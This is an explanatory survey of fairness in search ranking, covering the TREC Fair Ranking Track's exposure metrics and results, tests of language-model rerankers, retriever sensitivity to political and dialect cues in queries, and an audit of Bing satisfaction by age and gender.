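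*Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes the first Wikipedia evaluation. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), by the same four organisers, covers the next one.

### The task and its target

Volunteers who look after a subject such as agriculture or baseball form a WikiProject, and its coordinators need lists of articles to improve. If a system ranks articles about women or Africa low, editors may never get to them, and those articles will stay worse than the rest. Only about 19% of the 1.8 million biographies in the 2021 data are about women.

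In 2021, the organisers scored fairness by continent and gender, but told the teams only about the continents. In 2022, they used eight attributes: the subject's gender, occupation and location, and the article's age, popularity, source locations, number of other language versions and first letter. They included the first letter because editors often work through lists alphabetically.

In one task, participants produced a single long list of articles for a project's coordinators, with 1,000 articles in 2021 and 500 in 2022. In the other, they produced 100 shorter lists per query, as if many editors ran the same search on different days. In this second task, articles in poor condition counted as more relevant than good ones.

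The target for location and gender lies halfway between two distributions:

$$t_g=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_g+w_g)$$

Here $r_g$ is group $g$'s share of the relevant articles. For location, $w_g$ is the group's share of the world population. For gender, it is 49.5% for women, 49.5% for men and 1% for everyone else. If 20% of the relevant biographies are about women, their target share is about 35%. The other attributes use $r_g$ alone.

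Ekstrand and colleagues call this a compromise. Basing the shares on the relevant articles alone would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, while equal shares would ignore real differences between topics. Nobody knows what the shares would be without those biases, and a system can't retrieve articles that don't exist.

The compromise suits some topics better than others. For agriculture, 12% of the relevant articles with a known location are about Asia, which has 60% of the world's people, so the target is 36%. That seems reasonable, since people farm everywhere. For baseball, 85% of the articles are about Northern America and 7% about Asia, but the targets are 45% and 33%. A ranking with the same regional shares as the relevant baseball articles would therefore count as unfair, although much of the difference reflects where people play the game.

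### Exposure in proportion to merit

The track's measures build on research about how much exposure each group deserves. Singh and Joachims propose, as one option, that exposure should be proportional to merit, meaning relevance:

$$\frac{\text{average exposure of group }A}{\text{average relevance of group }A}=\frac{\text{average exposure of group }B}{\text{average relevance of group }B}$$

In the example of six job applicants, sorting by relevance gives men an average exposure of 0.71 and women 0.39. This proportional rule would give men about 0.56 and women 0.54.

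No single order of the six applicants gives exactly that result, so the method mixes several orders:

1. It finds the probability with which each applicant should appear at each position, so that expected relevance is as high as possible while the fairness rule holds. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.
2. It splits these probabilities into a set of ordinary rankings, each with its own probability.
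3. It draws one of these rankings for each user.

In this example, even giving both groups equal average exposure, which is stricter than the proportional rule, lowers relevance, as measured by DCG, by only 0.4%, from 3.819 to 3.803. But equal exposure ignores relevance. Singh and Joachims point out that if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the system would still put someone unsuitable in roughly every second place.

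The proportional rule has the opposite problem in that case, because no mix of rankings can satisfy it. It requires the men to get about 40 times as much exposure as the women, but with six people on the page, even the last three places get more than half the average exposure of the first three.

The rule also allows inequality within a group, since one woman could get most of the women's exposure. Biega and colleagues (2018) apply the same principle to individuals, building a series of rankings over which each person's exposure is proportional to their relevance. Both approaches need accurate relevance scores. If a system underrates women, they will get too little exposure.

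### Expected exposure over repeated rankings

For the task with 100 lists, the track adapted a method by Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), which compares the exposure each item gets on average with what it would get under an ideal policy. The expected exposure of an article $d$ over a set of rankings $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\epsilon_d=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{L\in\mathcal{L}}v_{\text{rank of }d\text{ in }L}$$

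where $v_i$ is the attention that position $i$ gets. Under the ideal policy, more relevant items always come first, and equally relevant items take turns. If $m$ equally relevant items occupy positions $a$ to $a+m-1$, each should therefore get the average attention of those positions:

$$\epsilon^*_d=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=a}^{a+m-1}v_i$$

Suppose two articles are equally relevant, and the top two positions have weights of 1 and 0.63. A system that always uses the same order gives one article a weight of 1 and the other 0.63. If it swaps them half the time, each gets an average of 0.815, which is the ideal.

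This differs from exposure in proportion to merit. If each of the six applicants' relevance scores counted as a separate grade, the ideal policy would always rank the three men first. It would mix women and men only if the designer treated 0.80 and 0.77 as the same grade.

To score groups, the organisers add up the exposure of each group's articles and compare the totals, $\gamma$, with a target, $\gamma^*$, that includes the world population shares. The expected exposure loss is

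$$\text{EE-L}=\sum_g(\gamma_g-\gamma^*_g)^2=\sum_g\gamma_g^2-2\sum_g\gamma_g\gamma^*_g+\sum_g{\gamma^*_g}^2$$

Lower scores are better. The first term, called disparity, is large when a few groups get most of the exposure. The sum in the second term grows when exposure goes to the groups that should have it. The last term is the same for every system.

### Attention-weighted rank fairness

The track scored the single lists with attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which Sapiezynski and colleagues first described. It compares each group's share of exposure, $e_g$, with its target share, $t_g$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence measures how far each of the two distributions is from their average, $m_g=(e_g+t_g)/2$:

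$$\text{AWRF}=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_g\left(e_g\log_2\frac{e_g}{m_g}+t_g\log_2\frac{t_g}{m_g}\right)$$

A score of 1 means exposure matches the target exactly, and 0 means all exposure goes to groups with a target of zero. The divergence is always defined, even if a group is missing from the page.

The table applies AWRF to a page of ten results with a target of 70% men and 30% women, using the logarithmic weights $1/\log_2(i+1)$.

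| Positions held by women | Women's exposure | AWRF |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 8 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 20% | 0.99 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 47% | 0.98 |
| none | 0% | 0.83 |

With women in the last three places, AWRF is 0.99, although they get a third less exposure than the target. The track's own weights treat positions 1 and 2 alike, which lowers the women's exposure to 18%, or 40% below the target, but AWRF still rounds to 0.99. For small gaps, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. Even a page with no women scores 0.83.

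The score falls even less when the underexposed group is smaller. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) gives an example in which a group with a 10% target gets almost no exposure, yet AWRF is about 0.948. Like NDKL, AWRF doesn't show which group is disadvantaged. An AWRF close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a ranking treats a minority fairly, and researchers should report each group's exposure alongside it.

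### Eleven million groups

The score has the opposite problem when it covers many attributes at once. In 2022, Ekstrand and colleagues treated every combination of the eight attributes as a separate group, which gave 11,176,704 groups. There are 21 categories each for the subject's location and the sources' location, 33 for occupation, 4 each for gender, first letter, article age and popularity, and 3 for language versions, including "unknown" where needed.

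A short list can cover only a few of these groups, so most of the target goes to groups with no exposure. Suppose the target is spread evenly over just 100 groups, and a page shows ten articles from ten different groups, each with the same exposure. No page of ten could do better, but its AWRF is only 0.24. The same page would score 1 if there were only those ten groups.

The scores on the long lists show the same effect, ranging from 0.62 to 0.83 in 2021, with about 30 groups, and from 0.44 to 0.52 in 2022. A low combined score therefore doesn't mean a system favours any particular group, and scores from different years or list lengths aren't comparable.

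### Which submissions became fairer

The track's final score for a single list is AWRF multiplied by nDCG. In 2021, the University of Glasgow had the clearest success. These are four of its five runs (a run is one submitted set of rankings):

| Run | nDCG | AWRF | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| UoGTrRelT1, relevance only | 0.212 | 0.656 | 0.137 |
| UoGTrDivPropT1 | 0.216 | 0.711 | 0.153 |
| UoGTrDRelDiT1 | 0.200 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
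| UoGTrDExpDisT1 | 0.207 | 0.830 | 0.176 |

The best run raised AWRF by 27% and lowered nDCG by only about 2%. The overview lists the methods without matching them to runs, but one description mentions Terrier, Glasgow's search software. The system in that description ranked articles by relevance, diversified the results by location and by a demographic attribute that the team had to infer, and then merged the lists. UoGTrDivPropT1 probably gave each group places in proportion to its total relevance score among the candidates, since the overview lists such a method and the run's name fits it.

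Reranking for diversity without group labels worked badly. One team, probably RMIT University, reranked BM25's results with a method that prefers articles unlike those already chosen. RMIT's nDCG fell from 0.208 to 0.004 after reranking, and its AWRF fell slightly, from 0.641 to 0.618. Articles can differ in many ways unrelated to gender or location, so picking dissimilar articles does not necessarily balance those groups.

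In 2022 no submission had a higher AWRF than a relevance-only run from Glasgow, which scored 0.525. The overall winner was tmt5, a run that NIST's *Participants* page attributes to the University of Waterloo. Its AWRF was lower, at 0.499, but its nDCG was much higher (0.724 compared with 0.604). The overall score is the product of the two measures, so a team can win through relevance alone, especially when AWRF hardly varies.

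Some attempts to optimise AWRF directly had almost no effect. An abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* describes a system that retrieves articles with BM25, then reranks them with models trained for a high AWRF. The description fits the University of Delaware's runs, where BM25 alone had an AWRF of 0.4719 and the best reranked run had 0.4723.

The combined score can also hide a change in a single attribute. The Glasgow team tested a reranker that diversified results to match the target exposure. Its AWRF over all attributes was almost the same as the relevance-only run's, and its nDCG was 1% lower. But the overview also reports a final score for each attribute, and dividing the gender score by nDCG gives a rough AWRF for gender alone, which rose from about 0.87 to 0.91.

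However, a system can improve its gender score without returning more articles about women. Articles that aren't biographies are grouped under "unknown" gender, and for one test query this group makes up 89% of the target, compared with 3% for women and 8% for men. A system can therefore score better by returning a more typical mix of biographies and other articles. The same would happen with occupation, which the data also record only for people. In every run, the final scores for gender and occupation were within 0.007 of each other.

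In the task with repeated rankings, fairness methods did poorly in 2021 and well in 2022:

| Year | System | Disparity | Match with target | EE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Glasgow, relevance only | 9.46 | 11.83 | 15.65 |
| 2021 | Glasgow, best fairness run | 7.10 | 4.94 | 27.07 |
| 2022 | Glasgow, relevance only | 2.24 | 0.079 | 2.22 |
| 2022 | Glasgow, best fairness run | 1.08 | 0.049 | 1.12 |

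The 2022 system used a multi-armed bandit to choose from a pool of existing rankings. This method tries several options and increasingly picks those that have worked best. It halved the loss, but the match with the target fell by more than a third.

Most of the improvement in 2022 came from spreading exposure over more groups. With 11 million groups, the match with the target is so small that it hardly affects the loss. A system that filled its 100 lists with 2,000 off-topic articles, each from a different group, would have a loss of roughly 0.18 by the track's formulas, far better than the winner's 1.12. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence that editors would have received fairer lists of useful articles. In 2021, when there were far fewer groups, off-topic articles made a system's score much worse.

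### Language models as rerankers

Researchers have since reused the track's data for newer systems, including ones that generate answers. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) used the 2022 data to test rerankers built on language models. Some newer rerankers write out their reasoning before they judge an article, which might help them consider a wider range of articles or lead them to justify existing biases.

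The researchers compared three rerankers they class as reasoning models (Rank1, ReasonRank and Qwen3-Reranker) with three others (RankZephyr, RankLLaMA and MonoT5). RankZephyr and ReasonRank compare several articles at once, while the other four score each article separately. MonoT5 has 0.3 billion parameters and the others have 7 or 8 billion. Classing Qwen3-Reranker as a reasoning model is debatable, because the paper's description of it mentions no written reasoning.

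Each model reranked the top 500 articles from several first-stage rankings. One used BM25 with the track's original keyword lists. Three others used ordinary queries that GPT-4o mini had rewritten from those keywords, with BM25, a dense retriever or a fusion of both. The researchers also built an "oracle" ranking from the relevance labels, with nearly all the relevant articles at the top. None of the prompts mentioned fairness.

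The table gives nDCG and AWRF for the top ten results, with AWRF covering all eight attributes.

| Ranking | BM25, keywords: nDCG | AWRF | Fusion: nDCG | AWRF | Oracle: nDCG | AWRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reranking | 0.247 | 0.338 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 0.886 | 0.352 |
| RankZephyr | 0.567 | 0.333 | 0.765 | 0.336 | 0.972 | 0.353 |
| RankLLaMA | 0.271 | 0.333 | 0.588 | 0.337 | 0.825 | 0.345 |
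| MonoT5 | 0.391 | 0.338 | 0.713 | 0.342 | 1.000 | 0.345 |
| ReasonRank (reasoning) | 0.455 | 0.337 | 0.747 | 0.339 | 1.000 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Reranker (reasoning) | 0.373 | 0.338 | 0.605 | 0.343 | 0.923 | 0.350 |
| Rank1 (reasoning) | 0.503 | 0.333 | 0.763 | 0.343 | 0.996 | 0.348 |

Relevance varied widely, but AWRF stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 in every setting. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness. They suggest that the rerankers learned only to judge relevance, that articles often don't mention attributes such as location, and that a reranker can't add groups missing from the 500 candidates.

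The data do not support such a strong conclusion. The researchers used a statistical test that treats two rankings as equivalent if their AWRF differs by less than 0.05, but the highest and lowest values in the study differ by only 0.02. AWRF also barely distinguishes BM25's mostly irrelevant results from a nearly perfect ranking, probably because ten articles can cover so few of the 11 million groups. It is therefore too insensitive to show whether reasoning matters.

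The single-attribute results are more informative. Samuel and colleagues report them for the oracle setting as AWRF multiplied by nDCG, so models with better relevance look fairer. Dividing by nDCG removes most of this effect:

| Ranking | Gender | Subject's location |
|---|---|---|
| Before reranking | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| RankZephyr | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| RankLLaMA | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| MonoT5 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
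| ReasonRank (reasoning) | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Reranker (reasoning) | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Rank1 (reasoning) | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These estimates suggest that four of the six models made the top ten less representative by gender, which the combined score did not show. Reasoning models are in both the better and the worse half, so reasoning still has no clear effect. The paper's remark that reasoning models are slightly fairer is based on the scores that include relevance.

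The lower gender scores may reflect a shortage of biographies in the results rather than a preference for men. For the topic of sailing, the rewritten query was "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats". Five of the top ten articles in the oracle ranking are about people, because the WikiProject includes sailors. Rank1's top ten, reranked from BM25, contains no biographies. Leaving out sailors is reasonable for this query, but it changes the gender score.

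Every model scored lowest on location. Samuel and colleagues attribute this to articles that don't state where their subject is. The target is probably another cause, because it is partly based on world population, so even a representative sample of the relevant articles misses it. For agriculture, a ranking with exactly the same share of articles from each continent as the relevant articles would score 0.92. A ranking of ten articles would miss the target by more if it were measured on 20 regions instead of seven continents.

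*Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), which Samuel and colleagues cite, found that language models used as rankers can show demographic biases. This is compatible with Samuel and colleagues' own finding, because a model can favour one group among similar articles while hardly changing a score spread over millions of groups. Researchers could detect such a preference by ranking counterfactual twins, as Jouanneau and colleagues did with freelancers' profiles.

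### Why fairness measures disagree

The earlier page with women at positions 8, 9 and 10 meets its 30% representation target exactly and has an almost perfect AWRF score. But a woman on this page gets on average 58% as much exposure as a man. This breaks the rule of exposure in proportion to merit if women and men are equally relevant, but follows it exactly if the women's average relevance is 58% of the men's.

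Raj, Wood and colleagues compare the design of such measures in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020). Some, including AWRF, use a distance between two distributions, while others use ratios or differences. Most let the researcher choose how quickly attention decreases down the page, but some have fixed weights or none. Some also take relevance into account, while others use only group shares. Two measures can therefore give different results for the same ranking without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

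Missing relevance judgements add to the disagreement. Researchers usually count unjudged articles as irrelevant, which affects merit-based measures and expected exposure. AWRF doesn't use the relevance of the articles in the ranking, though the track's target depends on which articles are relevant.

### Missing and guessed group labels

Missing group labels cause a different problem. Researchers can leave unlabelled items out of the comparison or treat "unknown" as another group. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* points out that one family of measures counts a list as perfectly fair if fewer than ten of its items have a known group, so a system could look fair simply because too few of its results are labelled.

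The track's labels come from Wikidata and vary in completeness. Wikidata has a gender for 99.98% of the people with biographies, but a country of citizenship for only about 74% of people. Ekstrand and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the missing locations are random or concentrated in some regions. If they are concentrated, they can distort both the measured exposure of those regions and the target it is compared with. Suppose 20 of 100 relevant articles concern Africa, and 10 of those 20 are the only articles without a location. Africa then appears to account for 10 of 90 articles, or 11% instead of 20%, which lowers its target. A system that gives African articles too little exposure could still come close to this lower target.

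The organisers had to infer the location of an article's sources from web addresses and publishers' names. When two or more assessors judged the same item, they agreed in 84% of cases for publishers and 81% for web addresses. Scores for source location are therefore less reliable than those for gender.

Guessed labels usually make a bias look smaller. Suppose women get 20% of the exposure, their target is 30%, and a program mislabels 10% of women and 10% of men. Women then appear to get 26%. If the target comes from accurate statistics, the measured gap is 4 percentage points instead of 10. If the target is calculated from the same guessed labels, the target rises to 34% and the measured gap is 8 points. Because AWRF depends roughly on the square of the gap, even the 8-point gap understates the divergence by more than a third.

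Labelling errors also make corrections for bias less effective. If 30% of the candidates are women and a system uses these guesses to give people labelled as women exactly 30% of the exposure, actual women get about 27%. If the program mislabelled 20% of men instead of 10%, their share would fall to about 23%, because more of the exposure meant for women would go to men. A woman whom the program labels as a man would gain nothing from the correction and could move down the ranking.

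## Queries that reveal the asker's politics or dialect

Many real queries reveal something about who typed them, because people with different politics or from different communities word the same question differently, though a query such as "person" or "sailing" reveals almost nothing. If a retriever reacts to such wording, two people with the same question can get different results even when the system has no record of who they are. Research on political leaning in search began with queries that anyone might enter, and later studies examined the asker's own wording.

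### Input bias and ranking bias

To find out whether a political lean in search results comes from the ranking, researchers need to know what the system could have returned. Outsiders seldom have this information, but Twitter used to offer a live feed of its public posts. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) used this feed during a week in December 2015 when both American parties held a presidential debate. They collected 8.2 million tweets that matched 25 queries, made up of 17 candidates' names and eight phrases or hashtags about the debates. Every ten minutes they also saved the top 20 search results for each query.

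They gave each tweet a score $s$ for its author's politics, from −1 (Republican) to 1 (Democratic). A program calculated the score by comparing the author's interests, judged by the accounts the author followed, with those of known Democrats and Republicans. The program correctly identified the party of 92% of US senators and 86% of ordinary users who stated their politics in their profiles.

Input bias (IB) is the average score of all $n$ tweets that match the query. Output bias (OB) covers the top $r$ results in order, and ranking bias (RB) is the difference:

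$$\text{IB}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,\qquad \text{OB}=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{x=1}^{r}\left(\frac{1}{x}\sum_{i=1}^{x}s_i\right),\qquad \text{RB}=\text{OB}-\text{IB}$$

Output bias is the average of the mean lean of the top result, the top two, the top three and so on. The later ARaB metric uses the same averaging for gendered words. Suppose five tweets match a query, three by Democrats (scored 1) and two by Republicans (scored −1). The input bias is 0.2. If the system puts both Republican tweets first, the running averages are −1, −1, −0.33, 0 and 0.2, so the output bias is −0.43. Subtracting the input bias gives a ranking bias of −0.63.

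The real results varied widely between candidates:

| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| Average of 3 Democratic candidates | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Average of 14 Republican candidates | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |

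For Sanders, most of the Democratic lean was already in the input. For Bush, the ranking turned a slightly Democratic-leaning input into Republican-leaning results. On average, the ranking moved results towards the candidate's own party, so it did not consistently favour either party. Sorting the tweets only by retweet count gave similar figures (a ranking bias of −0.46 for Bush), which suggests that the ranking mostly favoured popular tweets.

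Chance can't easily explain large values such as −0.40. A single page of 20 tweets drawn at random from an evenly split pool would typically have an output bias about 0.3 away from zero, but the published figures are averages over a week, with about 1,400 different tweets per query. Chance could explain a small value such as 0.05, the ranking bias for "democratic debate".

An author's politics also do not always show whether a tweet helps or hurts a candidate. A random sample of tweets by Democratic-leaning users in the results for "Donald Trump" consisted of criticism and ridicule. *Search bias quantification* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the study, compared Twitter with Google's web search. Google's results were more favourable to the candidates, mainly because they included the candidates' own websites and social media profiles.

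Small changes in wording also changed the political lean of the results. For three queries about the same event, the output bias was 0.53 for "republican debate", 0.31 for "rep debate" and 0.04 for "#gopdebate". Different groups of people use each phrase, so the searcher's wording determines whose tweets the system can return.

### Stance and ideology in news results

A text's stance towards a proposal is different from its ideology, since supporting legal abortion is a liberal position but supporting the Cuba embargo is a conservative one. In *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2021) measured both stance and ideology in the top ten news results from Google and Bing for 57 controversial questions, such as "Should Abortion Be Legal?".

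Three online workers labelled each article as for, against, neutral or irrelevant. Five others judged whether conservatives or liberals would answer yes to each question, and the researchers used these judgements to convert stances into ideologies. The researchers excluded questions associated with neither group, such as those about childhood vaccines, from the ideology analysis.

In the simplest version, the bias $\beta_q$ of a results page is the share of articles on one side minus the share on the other. The researchers averaged it over all questions $Q$ in two ways:

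$$\text{mean bias}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\beta_q,\qquad \text{mean absolute bias}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}|\beta_q|$$

Opposite leanings cancel out in the mean bias, as they do in the signed gender scores. The mean absolute bias avoids this but doesn't show the direction of the leanings. The paper does not reveal which engine is which.

| Measure | Engine 1 | Engine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stance, mean bias (positive = for) | 0.028 | 0.018 |
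| Stance, mean absolute bias | 0.260 | 0.225 |
| Ideology, mean bias (negative = liberal) | −0.137 | −0.129 |
| Ideology, mean absolute bias | 0.258 | 0.218 |

Neither engine had a significant overall stance bias, but both leaned significantly towards liberal positions. On average, a page of ten results had about 1.3 or 1.4 more liberal articles than conservative ones.

The mean absolute bias is harder to interpret because it is zero only if every page is perfectly balanced. If four of ten articles each take a side at random, it will be about 0.15. More than half of the measured values could therefore be due to chance.

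Gezici and colleagues compared the results with a target of equal shares, but did not measure the mix of articles that the engines could have returned. If news outlets published more liberal than conservative articles on these questions, a ranking that matched that mix would show the same lean. The study is therefore evidence of a liberal lean in what readers saw, but not evidence that the ranking favoured liberal articles. The labels are also uncertain, because the workers' agreement on stance was only fair (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement).

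### The same news story, asked from left and right

A balanced corpus removes much of this uncertainty. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, September 2026) used about 17,000 articles from AllSides, a website that groups coverage of the same story by outlets with different politics. The researchers kept equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, then tested whether the asker's politics affect which ones a retriever returns.

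The study first needed questions that differ in politics but not in topic. For each of 1,000 stories, a language model listed the frames (angles such as economics or fairness) in a centrist article. For each frame, it wrote one question that a left-leaning reader might ask and one that a right-leaning reader might ask, which produced 3,723 matched pairs. In the pair on whether a higher minimum wage is fair, for example, the left-leaning question is about reducing inequality and the right-leaning one is about lost jobs.

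The researchers also took 2,552 real questions from two Reddit forums, AskALiberal and AskConservatives. Because people of any politics can post there, the researchers used two language models to classify each writer's leaning from the body of the post, and kept only posts on which the models agreed. They then gave the retrievers only the title of each post.

For the top $k$ articles, the lean of a results page is

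$$\text{lean}=\frac{R-L}{k}$$

where $R$ and $L$ are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles. The gap is the lean for right-leaning questions minus the lean for left-leaning ones, so it is positive if askers get more articles from their own side. The table gives the gaps for the top ten results of five dense retrievers and BM25.

| Retriever | Matched questions | Reddit, relevant articles only | Reddit, all ten articles |
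|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.109 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.025 |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B | 0.025 | 0.186 | 0.033 |
| Octen Embedding 8B | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.048 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.136 | 0.056 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.195 | 0.009 |

Every retriever favoured the asker's side, and all the gaps in the first two columns are statistically significant. The pattern also held for lists of 5 to 100 articles. But the effect on a single page is small. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean of a ten-article page by 0.2, so a gap of 0.045 amounts to one such replacement for every four or five pairs of questions, and a gap of 0.023 to one for every nine pairs.

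The Reddit gaps look much larger in the middle column because it counts only articles that two language models both rated relevant. Pages with any such articles usually had about two, so a single article could change the result a lot. Across all ten articles, even the largest gap equals one replaced article for every three or four comparisons.

The matched questions control for topic, but the language model may have exaggerated how differently liberals and conservatives write. The Reddit questions are real, but the two groups may ask about different things. Because the two sets of questions have different weaknesses, the agreement between their results is more convincing than either result alone.

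### Health questions in two varieties of English

Tang and colleagues also studied dialect. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, which many Black Americans speak. White Mainstream English (WME) is the paper's name for what is often called standard American English. For each patient's question, the retriever had to find the doctor's reply to it in a corpus of 112,165 such replies from an online health service.

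The researchers used programs to rewrite each of 4,999 White Mainstream English (WME) questions three times with features of African American Language (AAL). They compared the reciprocal rank of the correct reply (1 divided by its position) for the original and rewritten questions. They also compared 647 real posts that a classifier had labelled as AAL with 659 real WME posts.

In the table, a positive gap means the correct reply ranked higher for WME. If the correct reply dropped from first to second place for one question in ten, the gap would be 0.05. The last column comes from a test in which GPT-5-mini translated the real AAL posts into WME.

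| Retriever | Gap, rewritten questions | Gap, real posts | Gain from translating the AAL posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen Embedding 8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

All the gaps favour WME, and all are significant except BGE's on real posts. Tang and colleagues conclude that dialect alone causes the disparity, and that real AAL speakers may face a larger one. They say the gap is about 1.7 times as large on real posts for all retrievers, but 1.7 is the ratio of the average gaps, and BGE's gap is smaller on real posts.

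The translation test complicates this conclusion. It keeps the patient and the correct reply the same, so if dialect caused the gap on real posts, translation should remove much of it. Translation removed nearly all of BGE's gap, more than half of BM25's and about half of Nemotron's. For the other three models it made no detectable difference, and the confidence intervals rule out gains above about 0.015. For those models, most of the gap on real posts probably comes from differences in what the patients asked, unless the translations lost helpful medical details.

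The rewritten questions probably overstate the effect of dialect, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. The programs introduced errors that no speaker would make, such as "Shems" for "I'm", and sometimes changed "I" to "she". The labels on the real posts are doubtful too. The researchers had to discard one empty post and eight very short ones that had been labelled as AAL, including strings such as "zzxczxc". A classifier that labelled these as AAL may also have selected posts by people who were learning English or typing carelessly.

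There is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar wording lowers the rank of the right answer, and that some retrievers are much more sensitive to it than others. It is less certain how much AAL itself worsens results for its speakers, especially with the three models whose results did not improve with translation.

### Does vocabulary explain the gaps?

A retriever could produce these gaps just by matching words. Left-leaning articles may use the same terms as left-leaning askers, and a respelled word may not match the doctor's spelling. Tang and colleagues tested whether word matching fully explains the gaps.

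One test scored each word by how much more often one group used it than the other, and added up the scores in each query. A regression then estimated the gap that would remain if both groups' queries had the same total. This adjustment reduced the gaps on the matched political questions from 0.023–0.045 to 0.018–0.038, but hardly changed those on the rewritten health questions. On Reddit, it removed between about 30% and 70% of the dense retrievers' gaps, and the remaining gaps for BGE and Qwen3 were no longer significant. The test was uninformative on the real health posts because the words that best separated the groups were "she", "periods" and "baby", which reflect the topic rather than the dialect.

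The researchers conclude that the bias goes beyond surface vocabulary, but the BM25 results undermine their test. BM25 scores documents only by shared words, so its entire gap must come from vocabulary. Yet adjusting for vocabulary left 0.038 of its 0.043 gap on the political questions and all of its 0.024 gap on the health questions. The adjustment, which uses a single total per query, evidently misses most of the effect of vocabulary, so the gaps that remain for dense retrievers could also come from words.

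Another test used simple classifiers to predict the asker's group from the query's embedding. They scored about 85% for political leaning and 99% for dialect on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall. In most layers of most models, the embeddings held more information about the group than the separate words did. Dense retrievers therefore have the information needed to treat the groups differently, but Tang and colleagues point out that the test doesn't show that they use it. The nearly perfect score for dialect may partly reflect the errors in the rewritten questions.

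The distinction between mismatched words and a bias in how the model represents meaning matters mainly to engineers, because rewriting a query can fix the mismatch but may not fix the bias. It matters little to searchers, who can't easily avoid their own vocabulary.

### Relevance or bias?

Left-leaning and right-leaning askers each get more articles from their own side, so neither side gains overall if both search equally often. An average over all queries, such as Gezici and colleagues' mean bias, could therefore be zero even if every results page leaned strongly towards the asker's side.

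The dialect gap benefits only speakers of the majority variety. An overall average can also hide the gap, because minority speakers contribute few queries. If one query in ten is in African American Language and the gap in average reciprocal rank is 0.05, the overall average is only 0.005 lower than it would be without the gap.

A reasonable defence of the political gap is that a question about lost jobs differs from one about inequality, even when both concern the same wage proposal, and right-leaning outlets may write more about lost jobs. If so, a retriever that returns their articles gives the asker what they wanted. In the Swiss argument study by Falk and colleagues, readers also tended to choose arguments by politicians who shared their views.

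However, people often put their opinions into a question without wanting them confirmed. Someone who asks whether a wage rise would unfairly destroy jobs may want to know whether it would. If articles from both sides answer the question equally well, ranking the asker's side higher adds nothing useful and makes opposing evidence harder to find. Tang and colleagues worry that this could deepen polarisation, though they did not test how readers respond.

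Their relevance labels can't show whether the gap comes from bias or relevance, because they record only whether an article is relevant, not how well it answers the question. Judges who don't know the outlet would have to grade each article on how well it answers each question. If the gap disappeared among articles with equal grades, differences in relevance would explain it. Until someone does this, "sensitivity to the asker's politics" describes the finding better than "bias".

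The dialect gap can't be defended in this way, because the patient's problem and the correct reply are the same in both versions of the rewritten questions. Ranking that reply lower for AAL gives its speakers worse service. A patient's background can justify different documents in other cases, and Tang and colleagues mention sickle cell disease, which is more common in some groups.

### Satisfaction with Bing by age and gender

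Differences in service are hard to measure in a live search engine, which has no list of correct answers. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) studied two weeks of records from about 4 million American users of Bing. It estimated satisfaction from behaviour, such as whether people reworded a query or stayed on a clicked page for more than 30 seconds.

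Women and men had similar scores, but older users scored better than younger ones on all four measures. This doesn't prove that Bing served them better. Older users more often searched for a particular website, which is an easy task, and slower readers stay longer on a page whether or not it helps them. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore tried three ways of making the comparison fairer:

- **Matching:** They compared only people who entered the same query, saw the same results and ended on the same page. The age differences became much smaller.
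- **Modelling:** They used a statistical model to allow for the topic and difficulty of each query. Older users still scored slightly higher, especially on difficult queries.
- **Pairs:** They took two people of different groups who had entered the same query, and counted only differences in behaviour too large to be explained by the groups' habits. Older users were more often the satisfied ones, but the probabilities were all close to 50%.

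Data on a rival search engine showed the same slight advantage for older users. The researchers think differences between the age groups are a more likely cause than worse service for younger users, because two separately developed engines would probably not share the same fault. This is plausible, but both engines could also have learned from similar users. People aged 35 to 74 made up about 86% of the Bing sample, so the small advantage went to the majority.

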